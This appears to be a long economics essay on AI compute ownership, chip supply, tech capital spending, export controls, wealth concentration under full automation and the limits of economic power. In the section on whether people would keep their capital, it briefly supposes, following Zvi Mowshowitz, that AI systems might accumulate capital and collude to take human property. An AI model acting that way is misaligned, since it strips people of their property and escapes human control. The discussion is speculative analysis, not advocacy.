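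If Sytsma's hardware-reinvestment loop is running, this gap should grow by itself, because the leader spends its AI income on more chips. The American lead in hardware is very large, but AI income has paid for only a small part of it so far.

### Who has the computing power

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million and its growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

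A few companies own most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about a quarter of the total. It also estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

That 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates these at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of the total in China, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Neither the 5% nor the 10% includes chips Chinese companies rent in other countries, so both understate what Chinese developers can use.

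OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. So a company can lead in AI while other companies, including some of its competitors, own the hardware it uses.

### Chips and electricity

China's share will depend heavily on what its own factories can produce. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia should ship 23 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times as much. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million in the third quarter alone.

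Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's processors are also weaker than Nvidia's, because Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The gap is smaller in value for money. At an assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's best 2026 chip moves as much data per dollar as Nvidia's, and moving data matters more than raw calculating speed for some uses of a trained model.

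Nvidia depends on other countries too. It designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* notes that the chips need critical minerals whose market China dominates. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in semiconductor supplies.

China has the advantage in electricity. It generates twice as much as the United States, and in 2024 it added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, against roughly 50 in the United States. Much of China's new capacity was solar, though, which produces power for only part of the day. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses 170 megawatts to run 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, so China has far more power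 than its chips can use.

The United States could end up with the opposite problem, plenty of chips but too little electricity to run them. By a rough calculation that includes cooling, Nvidia's 2026 chips will need at least 16 gigawatts in total, and most will probably go to American companies. Some states are already resisting new data centres. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) sketches a model in which a country with plenty of chips grows quickly until electricity or water runs short, then levels off. The model has no numbers, so it cannot show when this would happen.

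### Who is paying

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks capital expenditure at the four largest spenders:

| Company | Spent July–September 2026 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $135–145 billion |

The companies' total for the year, $720–740 billion, is nearly three times what they spent two years ago (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Not all of it is for AI. Amazon's figure, for example, includes warehouses, and only $51 billion of its $79 billion went to its cloud business.

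The companies don't report AI income separately, but most of their money clearly comes from advertising, online shopping and software. Over the past year, the four companies' operations together still brought in enough cash to cover all their investment, with $62 billion left over, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in.

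Amazon's shortfall over the year was $42.4 billion, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). A company can cover such a gap with savings, loans or money from partners. Meta is putting up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, leaving about $33 billion for others to finance. It will rent the buildings once they open.

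AI income is growing fast, though. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and revenue at Microsoft's cloud business rose 48%. Google and Meta also credit AI for recent growth in their advertising. But growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and some investors fear that people are asking chatbots instead. If they are right, AI is reducing the income that pays for Google's chips.

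Some of the cloud companies' AI revenue also comes indirectly from investors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI had $13 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. Its revenue has since reached $10 billion a quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but Landymore's (2026) *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter. Investors cover the losses, and OpenAI is raising more money from them at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

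Anthropic comes closest to paying for more hardware with its own income. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year before, and an operating loss of only $567 million. The company has also committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the latest quarter's rate, so Anthropic is counting on its income to grow.

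OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion that quarter, while the four big companies invested $210 billion. Even if the two had spent all their revenue on hardware, it would have covered 13% of that investment. Other AI sales would raise that share by an unknown amount.

Chinese companies have much less AI income to reinvest. Epoch AI finds that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. They also attract less private money. In 2024 private investors put $109 billion into American AI and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of nearly 12. *US vs China*, a website that quotes Stanford's figures, gives a ratio of 23 for 2025. These ratios exaggerate the difference in total investment because they leave out the Chinese state, which spent an estimated $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotech.

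### Is that enough to drive the loop?

Sytsma assumed that a leader would reinvest between 0.3% and 10% of its GDP in AI hardware each year. The four companies plan to spend about 2.3% of America's roughly $32 trillion GDP. Epoch AI estimates total AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP if it all took place in the United States. Both figures are in the lower third of Sytsma's range.

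Even in his flywheel example, with every other value unchanged and chips in short supply, the gap would slowly close if reinvestment were 2.3% of GDP. It would widen only if reinvestment exceeded about 3.6%. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which would be around 3% of US GDP and still below that threshold.

The yardstick probably overstates how much a lead in AI pays for more hardware. Sytsma's parameter measures how much extra hardware a country buys because it is richer than its rival. But Google would have had its search profits without any lead in AI, and investors are putting in money for income they hope to see later. Most of today's spending therefore comes from the leader's head start, not from what its AI lead has earned. That would change if AI revenue grew enough to replace the other sources of money.

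### Does wide use make models better?

Learning from use clearly works for narrow products. The recommendation systems at Google and Meta learn from what billions of people click on. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses records of which suggestions programmers accept to train the model that suggests their next edit. In September 2025, Cursor reported that a new version of the model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

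It has helped general models too. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on requests that customers had sent to its earlier models. People preferred the answers of a small version of InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But about 40 contractors produced the ratings used in training, and any well-funded rival could hire a similar team.

More feedback can also make a model worse. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people, and said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

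Records of agents' work should be more useful than ratings, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Anthropic evidently values such records, since in August 2025 it began asking consumers to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. But a company with few customers can get similar training data in other ways. DeepSeek trained R1 largely on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, when few people used its products. Moonshot had Kimi K2 practise with thousands of simulated tools. Other companies buy practice tasks or rely on distillation.

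The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic is another reason to doubt that having more users guarantees a lasting lead. OpenAI had by far the most popular chatbot and, in the third quarter of 2025, more than twice Anthropic's revenue. A year later Anthropic's revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's. Users may still have helped Anthropic pull ahead, if it learned from the programmers who used it most. But it may instead have built a better coding model first, which programmers then chose, and revenue figures can't show which happened.

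The lag between countries is just as hard to interpret. China has stayed four to eight months behind with far fewer customers abroad. This could be because learning from use is weak, or because it is strong but copying cancels it out. To tell which explanation is right, a leading company would have to train the same model with and without its usage data and publish the comparison. For now, the middle of Sytsma's range for learning from use looks too high for general models.

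### Price cuts, ageing chips and suppliers

Competition passes some of the gains to customers. Anthropic reported in its filing that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of its revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". So far these cuts have slowed income growth without stopping it, because customers are using so much more AI. The cuts would hurt income more if usage levelled off.

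Chips also lose value quickly. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. If the other three companies divided their spending the same way, the four would buy about $475 billion of this equipment this year, which is $79 billion for each year of use. If the equipment were obsolete after three years, the annual cost would double to $158 billion, and much more of the AI income would go to replacing old chips instead of adding to them.

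There is some evidence that the shorter chip life is too pessimistic. Anthropic complains that computing power costs much more when rented at short notice than under long contracts, so owners of existing chips can still charge a lot for them. Those prices could fall once supply catches up with demand.

Rapid growth in the world's total stock also erodes any lead. At 3.3-fold growth a year, if a company stopped buying chips, its share of the total would fall to 30% of its former level after one year and 9% after two. A leader therefore has to keep outspending its rivals, and chips it bought two years ago give it little protection from a follower that raises the money later.

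Developers like OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's computing power, as Epoch AI explains. That share cannot keep rising forever, so eventually they will grow only as fast as factories can make chips.

Suppliers also take a large cut. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power. In its 2025 financial year, the company kept 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs. At that margin, about $30,000 of the $40,000 price of a current chip goes to Nvidia's research, taxes and profit. Memory makers are gaining too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), memory has risen from about half to two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

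These suppliers sell to anyone they are allowed to, and their products sometimes reach buyers they aren't allowed to sell to. When engineers took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The cloud companies also rent to their competitors. Google helps run Anthropic's models while selling its own, so Anthropic's success helps pay for Google's chips. Anthropic is now building dedicated infrastructure, partly to avoid expensive short-term rentals.

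All this makes the loop weaker for a company than for a country. When Anthropic pays Google and Google pays Nvidia, the money moves between three American companies. The country loses what it pays TSMC and the Korean memory makers, and what customers abroad save through price cuts.

### Export controls since January 2025

The American government has also widened the gap directly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend the controls on chip sales to China into a worldwide system. Its AI diffusion rule let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries, and continued to shut out China and other countries under arms embargoes.

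One purpose was to stop China from getting computing power through third countries. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the researcher Lennart Heim explained that this is difficult because a company can put chips in Malaysia and use them from home over the internet.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. But it had just tightened the controls by requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to stay within the earlier limits. Nvidia then sold no H20s in China for a quarter, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports. That summer Washington let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

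In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip, in exchange for a 25% share. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export it. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) says the administration has "repeatedly about-faced" on the chip trade. The latest change, the November rule on foreign data centres, tightened the restrictions. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips in those centres. The newest chips are still off limits.

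The export controls have probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have. Before Washington tightened them in late 2023, Nvidia made 20–25% of its data-centre sales in China. If Chinese companies had kept buying that proportion, China might have around twice its present 10% share of computing power. This estimate is crude because American spending has grown so much that China's share might have fallen anyway.

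A single decision about exporting the H200 can matter a lot. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article that argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so three million would more than double the roughly two million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies China had at the end of 2025. The article also claims that Huawei could raise production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a 26-fold increase would match what Nvidia ships in 2026.

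The controls on memory and chipmaking machines may matter more in the long run than those on finished chips, because they limit what China can build for itself. They also give Chinese companies a strong reason to find substitutes. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers are starting to use Chinese chips to train models as well as run them.

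We can't infer much about the reinvestment loop from China's small share of the world's chips, because US export controls would keep China short of chips even if AI earned no money. If Washington lifted the controls, Chinese companies could buy chips with profits from their older businesses, much as American companies have, and the gap might narrow even while American AI income kept rising.

### Europe's plans

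Europe can buy the chips that China can't, but it has spent much less on them. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. The four American companies spend that much in about two weeks. She estimated that Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more.

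Later that month, the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects about 5% in 2031, with China at about 15%. Even 5% would require Europe to build quickly, because the total is growing so fast. The forecast counts computing power in Europe, whoever owns it, and American companies often build data centres abroad, so some of Europe's 5% could add to American profits.

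## Who ends up owning the capital?

As more of the world's income comes from chips, factories and robots, a person's income depends more on what they own and less on where they live or what they can do. In the past, owners who kept reinvesting could not widen their lead over everyone else indefinitely, because each extra machine earned less than the last.

### Why accumulation used to limit itself

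The diminishing returns that help poorer countries catch up also limit what owners of capital earn. Trammell and Patel explain in their December 2025 essay that anyone who builds more capital raises wages and lowers the return on everyone else's capital. Owners as a group can therefore earn less by saving more, like oasis owners in a desert who dig so many wells that water becomes almost free.

Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which here measures how readily firms replace labour with capital. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives the example of wages rising 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when it is above 1. In the standard formula with a constant elasticity,

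$$\frac{\text{capital's share of income}}{\text{labour's share of income}} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where $K/L$ is capital per worker, set to 1 at the start, and 0.3 is capital's initial share. If capital per worker rises 100-fold and nothing else changes, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity | Capital's share of income | Wages | Return on each unit of capital |
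|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | × 2.0 | ÷ 4,900 |
| 1 | 30% | × 4.0 | ÷ 25 |
| 2 | 81% | × 3.7 | ÷ 2.7 |
| Infinite | 98% | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, owners as a group earn 98% less after their capital grows 100-fold. If it is 2, they earn 37 times as much as before. Wages rise in both cases, so labour can lose most of its share of income while pay goes up. Economists' original growth model assumed an elasticity of exactly 1. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that this assumption ruled out the possibility that technology might benefit capital at labour's expense.

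Evidence from the economy to date favours an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) is more cautious and calls the elasticity contested and perhaps unstable. In any case, past estimates are based on machines that needed people to run them.

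### Piketty's argument after automation

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, because a large fund can hire better managers and has access to more investments. For example, American universities with the largest endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010.

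Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because he assumed an elasticity above 1, but is probably right about the future. They define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and even earn a lot, but their work would no longer be necessary for production. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and capital's share of income would approach 100%. This does not require an intelligence explosion. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share, even without automating research.

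Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of it, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, above the highest recorded for any country (0.63, in South Africa in 2014). In practice it would probably go higher, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which don't help make chips or robots.

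Differences in returns would then widen the gap. An investor who earns two percentage points more each year has about seven times as much after a century. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns because small investors cannot easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has more than doubled since 2000. Trammell sounded less worried in his later interview with Patel. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public soon, and guessed that ordinary people would find it easier to invest in the whole economy as AI reduced the cost of disclosure.

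Inheritance would matter more too. Today, young people can save from their wages, and founders of new companies can become richer than families with inherited wealth. If machines do the work of entrepreneurs, new fortunes would go to whoever owns the machines, and a family that spent its capital would have no way to earn it back.

### The most patient owner

The British philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the thriftiest savers end up with everything, and the economist Robert Becker confirmed it for a standard growth model in 1980. *On Ramseyʼs conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) proves a strong version for households that cannot borrow, in which the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time.

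The reasoning starts from each household's discount rate, the yearly return it requires to put off spending. Suppose one household requires 1% and the others require 5%. The patient household keeps saving as long as capital earns more than 1%, which drives the return down. Once the return falls below 5%, the others prefer to spend their wealth, and they end up living on wages alone.

This result therefore needs no automation at all. Full automation changes what happens to the impatient households, who would lose the wages they live on, and also stops the return from falling. Under a common assumption about preferences, each owner spends a fixed fraction $\rho$ of their wealth every year. If capital always earns $r$, the owner's wealth grows at $r - \rho$, and the ratio between a patient owner and an impatient one is

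$$\frac{W_1(t)}{W_2(t)} = \frac{W_1(0)}{W_2(0)}\,e^{(\rho_2-\rho_1)t}$$

Two hypothetical owners start with the same wealth and earn 10% a year. The first reinvests 90% of the income and spends the rest, which is 1% of their wealth each year. The second reinvests half. Their fortunes grow at 9% and 5% a year, so after a century the first owner is about 55 times as rich as the second (42 times if the income arrives once a year instead of continuously). The second owner's wealth has still grown about 150-fold.

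If capital earned 30% instead and each owner still reinvested the same fraction as before, the first would be about 160,000 times as rich as the second after a century. Faster growth makes differences in saving matter sooner, even if the growth rate is constant.

### What breaks up fortunes

Families rarely keep the same habits for a century. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) models an economy in which some people die in each period and leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is random. This is enough to stop the most patient people from owning everything, although more patient people are still richer on average. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) shows that less patient people can also keep some capital if people without capital keep entering the economy. This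 is one of two possible outcomes in the model, and public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can bring it about.

Dividing an estate greatly slows the growth of each heir's wealth. If the thrifty owner's family splits its fortune among three children every 30 years, wealth per heir grows at about 5.3% instead of 9%, barely faster than the other owner's undivided fortune. With four children, it grows more slowly than that fortune. But the family as a whole still owns just as much, and it can act as one owner if a trust holds the capital.

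Patel points out that heirs used to have no easy way to invest in the whole economy. He thinks the Rockefellers might be trillionaires today if they had been able to match its growth. Giving has also dispersed many fortunes, but charities can become large owners themselves, since American foundations generally have to spend only 5% of their assets a year. A foundation that spends the minimum grows at 5% a year if it earns 10%, and at 25% if it earns 30%.

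War or expropriation would have to be severe to undo a century of differences in saving. Even if the other owner lost nothing, the thrifty one would have to lose 98% of their wealth for the two to be equal again. A war that destroyed half of everyone's capital would leave the ratio of their wealth unchanged.

Trammell and Patel expect such interruptions to become rarer if AI makes societies more stable and helps people bind their heirs. AI might also help owners avoid reckless bets. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double in a year or lose 60%. It gains 20% on average, but someone who puts all their wealth into it each year loses 20% over one good year and one bad one, while someone who puts in a third each year gains about 7%. Investing a third follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel argue that if saving rates and opportunities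 are equal, people who roughly follow this rule almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

### Does capital's share go all the way to 100%?

Albrecht accepts that AI could push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 and raise capital's share of income. But a rise from 30% to 70% would still leave workers with a substantial 30% of income. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines can replace people perfectly at everything, or if capital grows without limit.

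For capital to grow without limit, each new machine must earn more than its depreciation plus the 3–5% a year that savers want in return for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder, because a chip loses value when a better one comes out. If the best hardware loses 30% of its value a year, it must earn at least 33% a year. With an elasticity of 2, the formula above implies that returns fall towards 30% of their starting level, so capital would keep growing forever only if it started out earning more than 110%. If returns started at 10% and savers needed 8% to cover both depreciation and waiting, they would stop adding capital after roughly doubling it, when capital's share of income had risen from 30% to 37.5%.

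Machines that need no workers might earn enough, though. Binder estimates that a fully robotic economy could double its physical output every year, which suggests returns well above 33%. Obsolescence also holds capital owners back less than wear does. A machine becomes obsolete because the same money now buys a better one, so an owner who reinvests gets more for it. Albrecht's middle case, in which capital takes most of the income but not all of it, is plausible as long as some essential tasks need people, but much less plausible once none do.

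Workers could do well for a long time before then. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which more AI lowers labour's share of income whenever the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1, but lowers wages only when it is above about 3. Korinek and Suh, quoted in Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. In their model, wages collapse if machines eventually take over every task.

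### Work that people want people to do

Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that human labour could also keep its value because customers care who does the work. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1% now, and workers moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have described. He expects people to go on wanting human artists, podcasters and partners, and thinks AI art may even make human art more valuable. He argues that if people still envy the rich when machines can meet every material need, they will also still want things from one another.

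Imas has some experimental evidence for this. In a study he ran with colleagues, people bidding real money for an art print offered much more when a person had made it than when AI had. When bidders learned there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell sharply, while bids for the AI print did not change. Buyers seem to have been paying for a connection with the artist. Imas thinks the same may apply to part of an ordinary job, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis after machines have done the tests and paperwork.

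Trammell doubts that such work would keep a large share of income. A Mongolian long ago might have predicted that once people had enough horses, yurts and yogurt, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still earn a negligible share of income. If machines keep producing new kinds of goods, people may never have all the goods they want.

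Saving makes it even harder for human services to dominate. An owner who reinvests 90% of their income can spend at most a tenth of it on human services, however much they like human company. Today, the reinvested money would still employ builders and engineers, but under full automation it would not. Imas replies that most people eventually want to enjoy their wealth, and that investing would become less attractive if returns fell. This is probably true of most rich people, but the few who never lose interest in accumulating would own a growing share of the capital.

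These predictions remain untested. Trammell notes that labour still gets about half of what Americans spend on computers and electronics, counting the whole supply chain.

### Who pays a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. In one respect, automation makes this easier, because governments no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage them to work hard. But higher returns let owners move their investments between countries more quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all the income into the other country, it takes about a decade for that country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first. If capital earns 100%,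 it takes a year.

Albrecht objects that workers would pay much of the tax even if every country imposed it, because savers who cannot move their money abroad can still spend it. If savers require a 5% return after tax and the government takes half, capital has to earn 10% before tax, so they let the capital stock shrink until it does. With an elasticity of 1, a capital share of 30% and no depreciation, the stock falls by 63% and wages fall by 26%. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would be about 10% worse off than without the tax. A higher elasticity makes the stock shrink further.

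This objection is strongest while workers still earn most of their income from wages. Once machines do everything, workers have few wages left to lose, and the tax's main harm is slower growth. People who own little might gladly accept that, since without redistribution they would get almost nothing from the growth. A tax that makes sense after full automation could therefore harm the same people if governments introduced it too early.

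Some taxes discourage saving less than others. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. In a January 2026 addition to the essay, they note that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. It would support people without capital, but would not by itself stop ownership from becoming more concentrated. To spread ownership, Imas and Trammell discuss universal basic capital, in which the government gives everyone shares. Imas prefers this to a monthly payment because a payment would leave people who depend on it at the mercy of whoever is in power, though someone would still have to choose which shares to give out.

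### Would people keep their capital?

All of this assumes that owners keep what they own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions as a matter of "basic math". But he finds it absurd to suppose that people would still hold most of the capital, make the important decisions and enforce property claims on any scale if AI surpassed them at everything. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

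AI systems might come to own the capital themselves. They would find it hard to trade and sign contracts without property rights. If they had those rights, they would probably invest better than people and spend less, so Ramsey's most patient household might be an AI. After a century, an AI that reinvested everything at a 10% return would be only 2.7 times as rich as the owner who reinvests 90%, but about 150 times as rich as the one who reinvests half.

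Zvi also thinks AI systems could agree to take human property while respecting one another's, since groups that kept their wealth after losing power have often had it taken. If people did stay in control, he wouldn't much mind someone else owning a galaxy, because a very small tax could make everyone rich. His objections matter most for AI far beyond human abilities. Courts and governments would have much more time to adapt in a slower transition where AI still depended on people. But Trammell and Patel's conclusions concern the very long run, when it is hardest to assume that ordinary property law will still hold.

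### Countries that save more

Differences in saving have a similar effect on countries. As long as production needs people, extra saving raises a country's income but not its long-run growth rate. If one country invests 40% of its output and an otherwise identical one invests 25%, the first ends up about 22% ahead in the long run, according to standard theory with a capital share of 30%. Now suppose machines do everything, and each year a dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output and 5% of the machinery wears out. The first country then grows at 15% and the second at 7.5%. After 30 years the first is more than nine times as large, even without superexponential growth.

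Low taxes may attract factories to a country, but another country that saves more could end up owning them. Trammell and Patel worry that a tax haven could attract so much capital that it would outgrow the countries trying to sanction it. Today's tax havens cannot do this because they have too few workers.

A country that relies on imported AI could also lose ownership of its existing capital. In one version of the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the foreign owner of the AI buys the entire capital stock. That version has no foreign trade, so the owner can only use its income to buy local assets. With trade, a range of outcomes is possible.

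Autocracies might gain because they can hold down consumption and force investment up. While production still needs people, forced investment runs into the same diminishing returns as any other saving. Under full automation, the extra investment could raise growth for as long as the regime lasted, provided the state invested well. A state that invested 50% of its output but wasted half of that investment would grow no faster than one that invested 25% and wasted nothing.

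The evidence on waste is mixed. The UnPopulist's *No, Autocracies Don't Make Economies Great* describes an analysis that found many apparently profitable Chinese state-owned companies lose money once their subsidies are counted. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule* discusses research that found no clear growth penalty for autocracies in general, though regimes built around one person do worse. Roser argues that autocracies can achieve catch-up growth, but that the only rich ones depend on exporting fossil fuels. This suggests that autocracies struggle to grow through invention, which would matter less if they could buy or copy machines that invent.

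Democracies might also choose to invest less. If voters tax capital and spend the revenue, so that investment falls from 40% to 30% of output, growth in the fully automated example falls from 15% to 10%. A country with fast-growing rivals might find that hard to accept. Giving citizens shares instead of cash would slow growth less, as long as they reinvested most of the dividends.

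## Does an economic lead give power over rivals, and what are the dangers if rivalry continues?

A country can be far richer than its rival and still be unable to make that rival give up anything it badly wants to keep. Sytsma cautions that a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance". His model ends with an income gap and leaves out the institutions, deterrence and political choices that determine what a leader could then do to a follower.

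### Why the bigger economy might win

Before 1945, a state's ability to defend itself depended on the size of its forces, and so ultimately on its population, economy and allies, as the political scientist James Fearon describes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The Second World War fits this description. In 1944 American factories built about 96,000 military aircraft, while Germany and Japan together built about 68,000.

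A leader with ten times a follower's output can match the follower's military spending by devoting 3% of its output to its armed forces when the follower devotes 30%. If robots and drones replaced soldiers, population would no longer limit the size of the leader's forces. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, one of the recommendations Burdette (2026) makes to the US military is to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, meaning large numbers of weapons. An emphasis on mass favours whichever country has more factories.

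Wealth can also buy allies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in return for their support, in a plan quoted by Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis. Daniels and Dohmen (2026) write in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that China hopes to gain influence by spreading its own models and infrastructure.

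Finally, a leader can control supplies, as the United States does with chips and China with rare earths. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the same collection as Fearon, suggests selling advanced chips only to buyers who meet agreed safety standards, possibly with remote off-switches in the chips. Whoever held those switches would have power over every buyer. But this kind of power tends to weaken with use, because buyers look for other suppliers. Ahmed and Chorev (2026) observe in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that governments increasingly see deep interdependence as a vulnerability.

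### What nuclear weapons change

Fearon argues that none of this would let a leader conquer a country with a well-protected nuclear arsenal. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea, 2% of the population of China and a tiny economy. Yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, because it can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army.

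He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poorer country can win the auction if it cares more about the prize. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most.

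To escape this, a leader would have to destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that control them, or build a nearly perfect defence. Each would have to be almost certain to work. If a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. At 99.9% each, it is still 90%. The attacker also could not know these percentages, because nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target.

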